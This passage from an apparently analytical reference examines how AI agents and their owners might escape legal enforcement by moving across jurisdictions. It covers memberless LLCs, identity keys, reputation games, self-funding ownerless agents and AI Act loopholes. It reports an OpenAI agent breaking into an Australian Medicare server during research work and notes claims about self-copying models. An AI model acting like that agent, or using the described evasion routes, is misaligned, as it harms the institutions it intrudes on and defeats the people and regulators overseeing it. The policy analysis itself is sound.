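Some European countries are stricter. Germany has traditionally looked at where a company is actually managed. In 2008 its Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss share company managed from Germany as a partnership, which can leave the owners personally liable for its debts. European Union law forbids Germany to treat companies from other member states this way, but Argentina isn't a member. A German court would have to decide where a company run by software is managed, and could well choose the place where the people who set the software's goals live.

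Under a 1979 inter-American convention, whose members include Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, each country recognises companies formed in the others. But the convention doesn't require a country to give a foreign company more legal capacity than its own companies have, and a country can refuse to apply foreign law that clearly violates its public policy. Brazil could therefore accept that a foreign automated company exists and still require it to have a human representative.

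If a country refused to recognize the company at all, the company would have trouble owning land or opening a bank account there, and might be unable to sue over an unpaid bill. It could still sell online to customers who paid in advance. Its owners could also set up an ordinary local subsidiary, but this would give the local authorities a company, and often a director, to hold responsible.

### A company with no members

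Some lawyers think software can already get most of the benefits of personhood without a new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners are called members. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but an LLC needs no board, and its members can write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

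Someone sets up an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers money or other property to the LLC and then resigns. The LLC still owns the property and can still make contracts, but it has no members, and the program determines what it does.

Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override that rule in some states. Where it can't, he suggests creating two LLCs and making each the sole member of the other, so that both always have a member and no human owns either.

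Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that this reading goes far beyond what legislators meant and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts rarely undo a business structure that complies with the statute, and that judges would struggle to say how much human involvement a company needs. Scherer seems right that a judge would look for a reason to reject a company with no humans behind it, especially if it had hurt someone. But somebody would have to bring a case first, and a company that drew little attention could operate for years without one.

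Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that Bayern's method works and considered it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones software controls. If one state banned software-controlled companies, they could convert to another state's form, and states that earn fees from registrations would have little reason to turn them away. He expected these companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is a great advantage.

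LoPucki's argument is the strongest case that agents could be more mobile than firms in law as well as in fact. An ordinary company that changes its registration still has owners and managers who live somewhere, but a memberless LLC would have no such people. It would still need a registered agent to receive legal papers in the state where it is registered, and would have to pay that state's fees. A state that identified such a company could cancel its registration, and a court could freeze its bank account. In practice, these powers would be hard to use because the authorities would first have to find out that no human is in charge.

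### Suing an agent as courts sue ships

Maritime law offers another approach for an agent with no owner. A court can hold a ship answerable when its owner is far away or hard to identify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) cites this as one precedent, and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately to solve practical problems. An AI agent could have the duty to answer a lawsuit without the right to vote or any claim to be conscious.

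Suppose a ship leaves Rotterdam with its fuel unpaid for and later docks in Houston. If American law gives the fuel supplier a claim on the ship, the supplier can sue the ship itself in federal court there. A marshal arrests the ship, which means it can't leave port. The owner can free it by posting security for the claim. If no owner comes forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the supplier from the proceeds.

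A court can order property forfeited even if its owner did nothing wrong. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the ship *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without its owners' knowledge. Owners who risk losing a ship have good reason to choose its captain carefully, and the owner of an AI agent might take similar care over its instructions.

The method works because a ship is valuable and hard to replace, and it has to enter a port sooner or later. An agent running on open weights has none of these features. Nobody would pay for a confiscated copy of a model that anyone can download. The server is worth a lot, but it usually belongs to a hosting company that has done nothing wrong. A court that "arrested" the hotel-review agent in Norway might find that another copy was already running in Brazil.

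A court could seize what an agent can't easily copy, such as its money, its accounts and its web address. American law already allows this for web addresses. Since 1999, a trademark owner who can't find or sue the holder of an infringing address has been able to sue the address itself, in the place where the company that keeps the official list is based, which for .com addresses is Virginia. The court can then order the transfer of the address even if nobody appears to defend it. An agent with a well-known address or a large balance would have more to lose than one that could start again with a new address and account.

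Courts have also allowed lawsuits against organisations designed so that there would be nobody to sue. The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading business, handed control to its token holders, who became the Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 and delivered the legal papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 a federal judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

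That judge could treat the token holders as an association of people. An agent without even token holders, perhaps because its owner has died or its company has dissolved, could aptly be called an "orphan AI", after the title of Fagan's "Orphan AI". American states face a similar problem with orphan oil wells, whose owners have gone bankrupt or disappeared. The states usually require drillers to post a bond before starting, so that some money is left to plug the well. A state could also require a bond from anyone who launches an agent meant to run unattended, but people who planned to abandon an agent illegally would probably not post one.

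### Does personhood free an agent or give enforcers something to seize?

The answer depends on whom victims could otherwise sue and on how much the new legal person owns. A company can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss from harming someone is:

expected payment = chance of being held liable × the smaller of the damages and the company's assets

Suppose an automated company with $20,000 can earn $30,000 by skipping a safety check. Its shareholders withdraw the $30,000 at once. There is a 50% chance that a court will later order the company to pay $200,000 in damages. Because it has only $20,000 left, its expected payment is $10,000 (0.5 × $20,000), so skipping the check is profitable. An owner who was personally liable and had $200,000 would expect to pay $100,000 and would do the check. Skipping the check would stop being profitable for the company only if the court could reach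 at least $60,000 of its money.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem of parties who can't pay for all the harm they cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Courts can sometimes recover money that shareholders took out of a failing company, or hold the shareholders liable if they abused the company form, but both take time and evidence. A legislature could address the problem in advance by requiring automated companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance. An insurer would have a reason to check how the agent works before covering it.

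If an agent has a known and solvent owner, giving it separate personhood without requiring a human or corporate owner would usually leave enforcers worse off, because they could take fewer assets and the connection to the owner's home state would be weaker. For an ownerless agent, it could leave them better off, because they would have a defendant with property in its own name. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related argument for letting AI systems own property and make contracts, partly so that the systems would have something to lose by breaking the rules.

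An ownerless agent has to register before anyone can seize its company's assets, and the agents that cause the most trouble are the least likely to register. A government could make registration worthwhile by allowing only registered agents to enforce contracts or use banks, but agents that needed neither could still stay unregistered.

The state where the company keeps its assets could also seize them most easily. If an Argentine automated company owned the hotel-review agent and kept its money in Buenos Aires, an Argentine court could freeze the account in a day. The Moroccan hotel that lost bookings would have to win its case and then ask an Argentine court to enforce the judgment, in a country whose government had created this type of company to attract such businesses.

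## Identity, reputation and money that an agent can take along

An agent's owner can copy its weights and records abroad in a few hours, but the agent also needs customers who trust it and some way to receive their payments. It may be able to take along a record of completed jobs, but any account or licence stays under the control of whoever issued it.

### Keys and credentials

An agent can identify itself with a cryptographic key pair, a secret number and a matching public one, which its owner can generate without anyone's permission. The agent signs its messages with the secret number, and anyone with the public number can check the signature. If the hotel-review agent uses the same key in Norway as it did in Ireland, its customers can tell that the new messages come from a holder of the old key. Nobody can cancel the key, but anyone who steals the secret number can sign as the agent.

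*ERC-8004* is a technical standard that uses such keys to list agents on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or on a compatible one. Registering an agent creates a token, and whoever holds the token controls the listing and can sell it. The listing links to a file that describes what the agent does, and a second registry collects customer feedback. No company can delete a listing, which is why *ERC-8004* calls it a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier".

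The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registrations by 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that named at least one service.

The other kind of identity is issued by someone else, who can withdraw it. Marketplace accounts and payment credentials are examples. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents make payments as small as a fraction of a cent. Each agent receives a credential, and the organisations that use agents can set spending limits that the system enforces. An earlier Mastercard programme requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay on a user's behalf. Visa has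 a directory that helps merchants recognise verified agents.

A card credential can cross borders too, since Mastercard does business in more than 200 countries and territories. The hotel-review agent could probably move from Ireland to Norway and keep paying with the same credential. But Mastercard could stop recognising the credential, so the move would at most protect the owner from the Irish regulator. As an American company, Mastercard also has to follow American sanctions law wherever the agent runs.

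Forms of money also differ in whether someone else can block them. A bank can close an account, but nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet on the blockchain itself, as Qu and colleagues point out. Many wallets, however, hold stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually a dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but its price swings widely and fewer suppliers accept it.

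### Keeping a name or dropping it

If the hotel-review agent keeps its key after the move, anyone can find it, including its old customers. The Irish regulator could publish the key with a warning that the agent posts false reviews, and booking sites in any country could then refuse to deal with it. The US Treasury has done something similar since 2018 by adding cryptocurrency addresses to its sanctions list. If the owner generates a new key, the warning no longer applies, but the agent has no record to show new customers.

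An owner who changes keys gives up the agent's record, which is currently worth very little on the ERC-8004 registries. Xiong and colleagues estimate that faking or ruining a reputation typically costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so by creating another address.

The researchers looked for groups of reviewers that seemed to be working together under many names. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. When they removed the flagged feedback, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no feedback left, as did 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base.

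A single rating can also distort a simple average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. The standard's designers expected outside services to rate the reviewers and filter out fake ratings, so that customers wouldn't rely on the raw average, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet.

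An owner loses almost nothing by abandoning a reputation record that is easy to fake. Records on established marketplaces are harder to fake because the marketplace can usually see whether a sale took place, but the marketplace can also close the account they belong to.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Economists studied this problem when eBay was new. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much people can trust each other when anyone can change names for free. They modelled a market as a repeated game. In each round the game pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. A player's score depends on both choices:

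| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **The player cheats** | 2 | 0 |

Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, but either could get 2 by cheating. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

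If players can't change names, a simple rule keeps them honest. Everyone cooperates, except that they cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect 2 points, and be trusted again under a new name in the next round.

Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with some probability, q. Starting again under a new name then has a cost. Cheating stops being worthwhile when that cost, multiplied by the chance of still being in the game, reaches the 1 point that cheating gains. In a large market where players rarely make mistakes, this happens when:

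(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q = 1

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, so α is 0.1. A player who cheats has a 90% chance of playing again. Under a new name, that player would meet an established player 90% of the time and lose 2 points with probability q. The other 10% of the time, the player would meet a newcomer and, also with probability q, miss the chance to take an extra point. The expected loss is 1.9q, so q must be at least 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.58. Established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to deter players from cheating and changing names.

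This hurts honest newcomers. Each time a newcomer pays dues, the newcomer's score falls from 1 to −1 and the established player's rises from 1 to 2, so the pair's total falls by one point. The average score in the market falls by α ÷ (2 − α), which is 5.3% in this example. If a fifth of the players left each round, it would fall by 11%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does noticeably better in a large market where players sometimes make mistakes. For example, players could agree to stop all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats. This would protect newcomers in theory, but a single mistake, such as a mistyped order, would end cooperation for everyone.

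In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are usually milder. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. When people arranged online to trade cards for the game Magic, the newcomer had to send their card first.

An owner who moves an agent and drops its name would lose income in the new market while the agent built a new reputation. If that loss came to $5,000, an owner who stood to gain $3,000 by escaping a rule would stay, and the enforcer would not have to do anything. An owner who keeps the agent's old key avoids the loss but also keeps the record of past violations.

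Under the model, agents could also raise dues for everyone. If owners often create an agent for one job and then delete it, α is high, and honest newcomers have to pay more to keep the others honest.

Friedman and Resnick considered other ways to make names costly. An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers from the start, but it could keep poor players out and still be too small to deter rich ones. A market could instead require a deposit that cheaters forfeit, but it would need someone to decide who had cheated.

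Their preferred solution was to give each person a single pseudonym for each market. An intermediary would check who the applicant was and refuse to issue a second one, but encryption would keep it from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. A cheater couldn't return with another trusted name, and honest users wouldn't have to reveal who they were. The scheme depends on knowing whether an applicant has applied before, which is hard to establish when the applicant is software.

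### When one agent becomes several

An owner can run a thousand identical copies of an agent, each with its own key. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets hold 58.5% of the ERC-8004 agent listings, so ten agents that a customer compares may all belong to one owner.

Copies of an agent weaken the dues system because they can trade with each other. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a newcomer's dues go to strangers. An owner with many established copies could pair a new copy with them and keep the dues while the new copy built up a record. The copies could also praise each other's work, as coordinated reviewers appear to do on the ERC-8004 registries.

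If all the copies instead share one key, one copy's cheating damages the record that the others depend on, so an owner with a thousand copies has more to lose from cheating than an owner with one. But customers can't tell which copy they are dealing with, and if two copies later go to different owners, both can sign with the old key and claim the whole record.

A record can also become misleading when the agent changes. If an owner replaces the agent's model with a cheaper one, the good reviews describe the previous model's work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an identity should link the name to the operator, the model version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Customers could then see that the model had changed, but they would still have to decide how far to trust the old record.

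*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identification that a court or customer might ask for. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who is responsible for it. If a court can hold the owner liable for everything an agent's copies do, the number of copies hardly matters. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs into lasting units with stable goals. The article argues that the law needs this as well, because owners can't fully control their agents, so penalizing an owner may not change what an agent does.

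The article's solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans would own and AIs would run. An AI running an A-corp would want to share control only with AIs with the same goals, since AIs with different goals might spend the money on something else. The article predicts that A-corps would therefore settle into stable units that respond to fines and lawsuits. Courts could count A-corps and let the AIs work out which copies belonged to each.

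The proposal gives an agent something it can't copy, because two copies can both sign with a key but can't both spend the same $10,000. No one has tested whether AIs would sort themselves as neatly as the article predicts, and today's agents mostly follow an owner's instructions, so they may not have stable goals of their own. An owner who could empty one A-corp and register another the next day would again have a pseudonym that is easy to replace, unless the registry checked who was behind the new one.

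### Credentials that expire

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry of AI agents. They observe that current technical systems can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), every registered agent would have at least one identified person or company behind it, and organisations would admit only registered agents. Software would check an agent's legal authority whenever the agent acted, and revoking that authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

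Revocation works only if someone notices a problem and acts on it. Credentials that expire by default would remove that requirement. Suppose the hotel-review agent's owner has to renew its credential every 24 hours. If the owner dies, loses control of the agent or loses a court case, the renewals stop. Within a day, booking sites and payment companies that check credentials would refuse the agent, even if nobody knew where it was running.

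Websites already use expiring credentials. A secure site needs a certificate, and public certificates issued since March 2026 are valid for at most 200 days. When a certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away. A site's owner can't avoid the warning by moving the server to another country, because the check happens in the visitor's browser. The system works because a few companies make nearly all the browsers people use, and all of those browsers check certificates.

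Agents don't yet have an equivalent of the browser. A booking site that refused unregistered agents might lose business to a rival that accepted them, so each site has a reason to wait for the others. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also suggest that governments could require registration to take part in the economy. That would solve the problem within one country, but an agent could still serve customers in countries without such a rule.

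Expiry would also give a lot of power to whoever renewed the credentials. If a government controlled the registry, it could shut out an agent that published criticism of the government, and a technical fault could stop thousands of law-abiding agents at once.

### Agents that pay their own way

The strongest version of the mobility claim concerns an agent that has no owner and earns its own living. No court could threaten its owner, and it would not stop when a sponsor ran out of money. Qu and colleagues state the condition for such an agent to support itself:

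expected revenue ≥ cost of inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation and architecture. In the first results, from October 2025, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. If a client pays $200 for a finished project, an agent with that success rate earns an average of $5 per attempt and loses money if an attempt costs more. With a 25% success rate, it could spend up to $50 per attempt without losing money. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the original score is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. But an agent that fails most of its clients also gets a bad record, and if it changes its name, it has to earn clients' trust again as a newcomer.

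An agent doesn't need to be good at everything to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax says its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. At that price, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for everything else. The $200 is the developer's own figure, and one week doesn't show that the income would last, since a website could stop paying for mass-produced posts at any time.

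The chatbot Truth Terminal received $50,000 in Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong report that its supporters launched a cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion. They present the case as evidence that an AI agent can take part in significant economic activity by itself. But the $50,000 came from one wealthy investor and the price of GOAT depended on speculators, so neither shows that an agent can earn a steady income by selling its work.

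Gifts can still keep an agent running without revenue. At a dollar an hour, a $50,000 gift would pay for more than five and a half years of operation. Few agents will receive that much, and Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency.

The break-even condition also shows what share of businesses would have to check credentials to stop an unregistered agent. Suppose the agent earns $100 a day from customers who all spend the same amount, and costs $40 a day to run. It could lose up to 60% of its revenue without losing money, so checks by half its customers wouldn't be enough. If its profit margin were only 10%, losing a little over a tenth of its customers would make it unprofitable. Checks by suppliers could work faster, because an agent that can't rent a server has no way to serve customers.

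### Would central control prevent such agents or only make them rare?

Cloud companies, payment companies and governments can all obstruct an agent with no owner. Qu and colleagues argue that this centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", although some people conclude that such agents will never get far. An agent might spread its work across several companies and countries so that no single one could stop it. Anthropic researchers suggested in October 2026 that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data center, though the copies would still have costs to cover.

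The argument establishes less than it may seem to. A single ownerless agent running at a small profit would make its conclusion true, and it is hard to prove that no such agent can ever exist.

Qu and colleagues also give a reason to expect that most self-funding agents will have owners, because a developer who builds a profitable agent will usually want the profits. The agent and developer might share a wallet, from which the developer can withdraw money and so stop the agent from operating. Or the agent might have its own wallet and, once the balance passes a set amount, send part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do. In either case, an investigator could follow the payments to a person. An agent that pays nobody would have to come from someone who wanted to run an experiment,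 make a political point or cause harm.

Hu and Rong are more worried about what happens when investigators do find people. Responsibility for an agent on a blockchain may be divided among its designers, the companies that supply computing power, the people who maintain the blockchain and the investors who bought its tokens, and each can say that the others had more control. Qu and colleagues propose that courts be able to freeze the agent's funds, and that anyone who materially helped deploy it or benefited from its deployment also remain liable.

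For most rules, making ownerless agents rare would be enough, since a law can work well without stopping every violation, as Goldsmith argued about the early internet. But identity checks could also change which ownerless agents remain. Honest customers would turn away an agent without a credential, while criminals might not care. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may drift into fraud if fraud pays better, and shutting it out of legal markets would strengthen that incentive. A single ownerless agent running a successful phishing scheme could empty thousands of bank accounts, doing far more harm than a hundred writing hotel reviews.

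## When one enforcer's rules become optional

Moving an agent to another country changes where it runs, but its customers and the people it harms stay where they are. Many laws therefore apply to what a business sells in a country and the effects it has there, even if all its servers are abroad. These laws reduce what an owner gains by moving an agent, if the government can find the agent and still has something to take or withhold from its owner.

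### Laws that follow the customer

A US federal appeals court applied this idea to a cartel in 1945. It held in *Alcoa* that American competition law could cover an agreement that foreign aluminium companies had made abroad, if they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did.

Companies have since tried to use the location of their servers as a defence. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a lawsuit against Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of people's faces. Google argued that the law didn't apply because the processing had happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. The ruling only let the case go ahead, but it shows that a judge may give more weight to where the users are than to where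 the computers are.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, takes the same approach. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also applies to foreign companies that provide or use an AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose a bank in Madrid sends its loan applications to a contractor in Manila, which scores the applicants with an AI system. Even if the contractor has no office or server in Europe, the Act covers its system because the bank uses the scores in Spain.

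The hotel-review agent falls under the Act for the same reason, and still would after moving from Ireland to Norway or Brazil. The Act would impose few duties on it, though. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Other EU law already bans fake reviews, also regardless of where the server is.

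### Ways around the AI Act

A company that wants to keep its European income without following the Act could try to rearrange its business. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

The contractor in Manila could hire a clerk to read each score and send the bank a decision. It could then argue that the bank uses the clerk's decision, not the AI system's output. The Act's preamble says the law should cover output "intended to be used in the Union", so a court might reject the argument if the clerk nearly always followed the score. People tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, as Yew and colleagues note. The clerk also costs money and lives in a particular country, so an agent that needs a clerk for every decision loses much of the advantage of being software.

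An ordinary program could take the clerk's place. In an example from the same paper, AI models outside the Union label the speech, sound and images in a video, and a program with fixed rules combines the labels into a single tag. Only the tag goes to Europe, where people use it to search for videos. This arrangement is as easy to move as the agent. But the legal argument seems weaker than the one about the clerk, because nobody exercises judgement between the models' output and the European user.

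Developers might also train their models outside the Union. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but lawyers disagree about whether that law covers training done elsewhere.

The Act's exemptions offer another route. It largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure duties. It also waives some duties for open general-purpose models. These exemptions help developers more than they help owners of self-hosted agents. A company that uses an open model to screen job applicants must still follow the rules for high-risk systems.

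A separate exemption covers systems and models that exist only for scientific research and development. It doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label a product as research for as long as possible. The Act also exempts most testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It might or might not cover a model that causes harm during development.

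Yew and colleagues present most of these manoeuvres as predictions. They found little evidence of companies using them against the Act, which was new in 2025, and relied mainly on examples from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

### The Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and test the model. Under Article 93 it can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the Union, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

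This power works best against hosted models, since a provider can cut off its European customers within hours. But if the Commission made Mistral withdraw Large 4, anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have a copy.

The Commission also needs someone it can fine. The Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union, but it exempts many open-weight developers. A foreign developer with no European office or sales could ignore a fine. The Commission would then have to rely on European companies refusing to use the model.

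### How states and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this kind of contest as a game in which the sides take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies choose whether to comply with the rules or evade them. If a company evades them, the government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can then give in or leave the market.

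A company complies if evasion would cost more than compliance, or if it fears that evasion would lead to stricter rules. A government may tolerate evasion because it lacks the technical staff to detect it or the foreign help to stop it. Companies that follow the rules are then at a disadvantage to those that ignore them.

Lancieri and colleagues give Google and Meta as examples of companies that left China because of its censorship laws. Google fits, since it stopped censoring its Chinese search service in 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong. Meta is a poor example because China blocked Facebook in 2009.

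Agents are easy to copy, which helps their owners evade rules, but an owner loses as much by leaving a market as a firm with the same customers would. Once a government extends its law to everything sold in its territory, moving an agent to a server in another country no longer changes which rules apply.

The game leaves out the possibility that an owner could announce that the agent had left a market and secretly continue to serve customers there. This matters more for agents than for firms, because a firm with shops or local staff would struggle to do it, while an agent that works entirely online might succeed for years.

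### The OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance programme Medicare. The case shows what a state can do when an agent harms it and the company responsible is abroad, although nobody had moved this agent to escape a rule.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the server behind Medicare's statistics portal carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created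 a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

A Senate inquiry then wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking them to appear in Canberra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A separate joint parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear there and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

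Kwon apologised and promised that OpenAI would report future breaches immediately, even if it didn't yet understand them, and would search its records back to November 2025 for others. It was also setting up a local taskforce on the risks of more capable AI, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

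Australia had no way to compel most of this. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI still had reasons to cooperate. It hopes to expand in Australia, where it needs public support, and The Straits Times describes its apology as aimed at a global public as well as an Australian one.

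The hearing also showed how much Australia relied on OpenAI for information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't sent its email. If the agent had been self-hosted by an anonymous owner, nobody would have reported the breach or come to Sydney to apologise for it.

Australia has not punished OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewritten news report, says the federal police told parliament they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but the police's explanation doesn't establish that. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*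 (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese avoided a direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

In November Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This would make it harder for a company to avoid blame by saying nobody had told the agent to break in.

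Some of these plans are less firm than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only that the government "consider" making it mandatory. Even a strict law would depend on companies' own records unless agencies became better at detecting intrusions. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time will probably receive some protection from penalties, which would encourage them to admit breaches that nobody else has noticed.

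The new penalties would also work better against OpenAI than against an owner with no Australian business. OpenAI has local customers to lose, and the government could fine it for hiding a breach.

### A formula for leaving

An owner deciding whether to move an agent has to compare the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of escaping it. The model below is this reference's own simplification, with invented numbers. An agent leaves if:

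c > m + ρV

Here c is the yearly cost of complying with the rule, and m is the yearly cost of moving, with any one-off expense spread over several years. V is the yearly value that the enforcer can still reach after the move, such as profit from customers in its territory. The last term, ρ (rho), is the share of V that the owner expects to lose by breaking the rule from abroad, after allowing for the chance that the enforcer never notices.

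Suppose compliance costs 10 a year and ρ is 0.5.

| | m | V | m + ρV | Result when c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 30 | 60 | 60 | Stays |
| Self-hosted agent with the same customers | 1 | 60 | 31 | Stays |
| Self-hosted agent with its owner and customers abroad | 1 | 4 | 3 | Leaves |
| Hosted agent | 25 | 0 | 25 | Stays |

The firm would have to move staff and equipment, and would still risk half of the 60 it earns from customers in the enforcer's territory. The self-hosted agent can move almost for free, but it has the same customers and would risk the same 30. The agent whose owner and customers are abroad has so little within the enforcer's reach that it leaves.

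The hosted agent has nothing left to lose after a move, but its moving cost is high. To escape a state that can give orders to its provider, it has to switch to an open model, and it would then do worse work and earn 25 less each year. If open models improved enough to reduce that loss below 10, the agent would leave.

Cheap copying therefore lowers m but doesn't change V. This still weakens the enforcer, because the owner will leave if a rule costs more than m + ρV. For a business with these customers, that limit falls from 60 to 31 when an agent replaces the firm, so a rule that cost 40 a year would drive away the agent but not the firm.

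The enforcer also has to become better at catching violations. The firm in this example would stay even if nobody punished it from abroad, because moving alone costs 30. The self-hosted agent with the same customers stays only if ρ is at least 0.15, since 1 + 0.15 × 60 = 10. If the enforcer notices one violation in five and then takes half of V, ρ is only 0.1, the total is 7, and the agent leaves even though all its customers are in the enforcer's territory. Australia learned about the Medicare breach from the company responsible, so a one-in-five chance of detection doesn't seem too pessimistic.

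Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or €100,000 a year over four years. If moving costs €10,000 a year and ρ is 0.5, a self-hosted agent's owner would comply only if the agent made at least €180,000 a year in profit from European customers. A small business that sold mainly to other regions would probably stop following the Act, while one with large European sales would pay to comply.

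The formula assumes that the owner cares only about money and can estimate ρ. It also leaves out the option of staying and secretly breaking the rule, which may be cheaper than moving or complying if detection is rare enough.

### Running copies under several sets of rules

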